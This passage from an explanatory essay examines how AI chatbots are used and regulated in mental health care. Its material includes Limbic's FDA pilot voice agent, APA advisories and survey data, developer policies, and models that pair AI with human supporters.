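One chatbot, Limbic's Unpacked, has nevertheless reached American patients with the agency's knowledge. It is a voice agent that phones people for 20-minute sessions of CBT. Limbic is testing it in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies offer devices without prior authorisation while they collect data on how well the devices work. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Unpacked is for people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who have clinically significant depression or anxiety. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over.

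*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) lists the people Limbic excludes, including anyone with suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder, an eating disorder or dementia. The carer might qualify, but the carer's mother would not. The wording of the Illinois Act seems to forbid licensed clinicians there from working this way, because the AI talks to clients directly. A federal pilot can therefore allow a phone call that a state law forbids.

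UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, uses the first patient-facing language model that the FDA cleared. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under the doctor's plan, and the language model handles the conversation. The developers therefore kept the model away from dosing, the guidance that could do the most harm.

### Britain's health service

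Britain also regulates this software as a medical device, and one company works under both systems. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic was the first maker of a mental health AI product to gain Class IIa certification in the United Kingdom, which requires an independent body to assess the device. Its product there, Limbic Care, combines on-demand conversational support with guided CBT exercises.

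England's NHS Talking Therapies service divides the work mainly by severity. People with milder depression or anxiety often begin with guided self-help, working through CBT materials while a practitioner checks on them in short sessions. If this does not help enough, they move up to a therapist. The materials provide much of the guidance, while the practitioner encourages people and notices when they are getting worse. This arrangement is older than LLMs, and a chatbot could replace the materials without changing the practitioner's role.

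### The American Psychological Association's advice

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) tells the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment. It says they may be a "supportive adjunct" to professional care, but not a replacement. The association warns that a chatbot can create a false sense of therapeutic alliance, because the relationship is one-sided.

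This position differs from the guidance-only claim because the association is at least as doubtful about guidance as about emotional support. It finds no consensus that chatbots have the abilities needed for diagnosis, feedback "or even advice in most cases". It also uses "emotional support" more broadly than many critics of chatbots do. Its examples are alternative perspectives, advice about relationships and suggestions for improving one's mood, most of which are guidance.

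Some of its advice to developers would deliberately make chatbots worse at support. It recommends fewer humanlike features, reminders to take breaks, and limits on memory, so that users do not feel they are in a continuing relationship. A chatbot with no record of last week's quarrel would be less likely to foster dependence, but the carer would have to explain everything again each night.

The association asks clinicians to raise the subject themselves, since Bernaerts and colleagues found that patients may not mention a chatbot otherwise. It also asks them to find out which tools a patient uses, go over any advice the patient has received, and agree on limits. A patient with social anxiety might, for example, rehearse introductions with a chatbot and then practise them with people. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for doctors, recommends first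 asking what need the patient wants to meet, then choosing a tool that meets it.

By 2026 the advice to the public had become more practical. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* suggests that people check health information with a clinician, ask the AI for research-backed strategies, prompt it to challenge their thinking, and keep it from cutting into sleep or time with others. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* also suggests preparing for appointments and organising one's thoughts.

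The same release describes a survey of 1,242 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had heard or noticed that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, but 36% saw some dependence and 15% saw distorted thinking or delusions. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

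### What developers train chatbots to do

Companies that make general-purpose chatbots tell users that chatbots do not replace professional care, but they do not train their chatbots to withhold comfort. OpenAI explained in its 2025 posts on sensitive conversations that it trains ChatGPT to respond to talk of self-harm with empathy and steer the person towards help. It also wants ChatGPT to encourage users' other relationships. In one example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and ChatGPT's recommended reply is a friendly explanation that it is meant to add to what people give, not replace it.

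Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, takes a similar position. Under it, Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Critics who think caring requires feelings will object to the word "cares".

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. They therefore restrict personalised clinical guidance more than they restrict sympathy.

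### AI for exercises, people for the relationship

In the arrangement closest to the guidance-only claim, AI provides information and exercises while people provide the relationship. Syracuse University takes nearly this position in *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health*. It does not recommend AI for emotional support, but considers it helpful for stress-reduction skills, habit tracking and "general guidance one might typically seek from a friend". MedTech Dive reports that the company SonderMind plans to offer an app in addition to therapy or medication in the TEMPO pilot.

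This arrangement relies on all three premises, including that the model is good at guidance and that support involves something the model lacks. The premise about guidance holds up well for general information but is weaker for personal advice, so the arrangement works best when a clinician has already chosen the exercise. If the carer's therapist suggests writing down what came before each outburst, a chatbot can prompt the carer every evening and organize the notes for the next session.

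The weakness of this division is that guidance and emotional support are hard to separate. A student who asks a chatbot instead of a friend may miss the comfort that would have come with the friend's answer, as Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests. A service that sends every practical question to a chatbot may need to give people other reasons to talk to each other.

### AI that coaches human supporters

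In a second arrangement, the carer talks to a volunteer, and the AI advises the volunteer on what to write. In a 2023 trial with 300 supporters on TalkLife, a peer-support platform, Ashish Sharma and colleagues tested an AI tool that suggested changes to supporters' draft replies. It raised the empathy expressed in replies by about 20%, and by about 39% among those who said they found it difficult to give support. Kumar and colleagues' AI coach, which gave people feedback between practice conversations, also produced a large improvement.

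This arrangement relies on the second and third premises, that support needs something beyond suitable words and that the model lacks it. If words were enough, the volunteer would be unnecessary. The first premise applies only in an unusual form, because the model guides the helper rather than the person in distress. The arrangement also suits volunteers who care a great deal but give unwanted advice, which coaching can correct.

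Volunteers who are coached before a conversation still write their own messages. A tool that rewrites messages during the conversation may make people suspect AI editing, and that suspicion lowers their ratings of a reply. The Illinois Act exempts peer support, so a coached volunteer there would probably carry less legal risk than a chatbot that claimed to be a therapist. But coaching cannot help where there are too few volunteers.

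### AI as the first step

The third arrangement uses a chatbot when no person is available, for example at night or while someone waits months for therapy. The case for it needs only the first premise. Defenders of the guidance-only claim can support this arrangement because the carer will at least get information and exercises, while those who reject the claim will expect the carer to get emotional support too. Among the psychologists surveyed, 40% were optimistic that chatbots will help patients when no professional is available.

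Supporters of this arrangement often object that critics compare chatbots with a good therapist, when people on a waiting list have no therapist. This is a strong objection to rules that remove chatbots without providing a person instead. The Illinois Act does not shorten waiting lists. It may even push people from clinician-supervised chatbots to unsupervised general-purpose ones, because it prohibits the supervised ones more clearly.

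The objection does not refute the guidance-only claim, because having no one else to talk to is a reason to offer the carer a chatbot, not evidence that the chatbot can give support. The objection also understates the other help available. Someone waiting for a therapist may still have a helpline, a peer group or a relative, and in Limbic's trial a digital workbook reduced symptoms as much as the chatbot did. For a health service, the fair comparison is between the chatbot and the cheapest help it could offer everyone on the waiting list.

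The American Psychological Association says researchers still have to study the safe use of AI for people on long waiting lists. It also warns that investing in unregulated chatbots in place of human care would be "an abdication of our responsibility". The danger is that a health service will count people as treated once they have a chatbot. The service can guard against this by keeping their place in the queue and giving them a person to contact if they get worse.

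The people who most need that contact are often the ones the chatbot is unsuitable for. Limbic excludes callers with suicidal thoughts or psychosis from Unpacked, and SonderMind's app has similar exclusions. If a service offers only a chatbot while people wait, those with the most severe problems may get nothing, unless the service uses the clinician time it saves to see them sooner.
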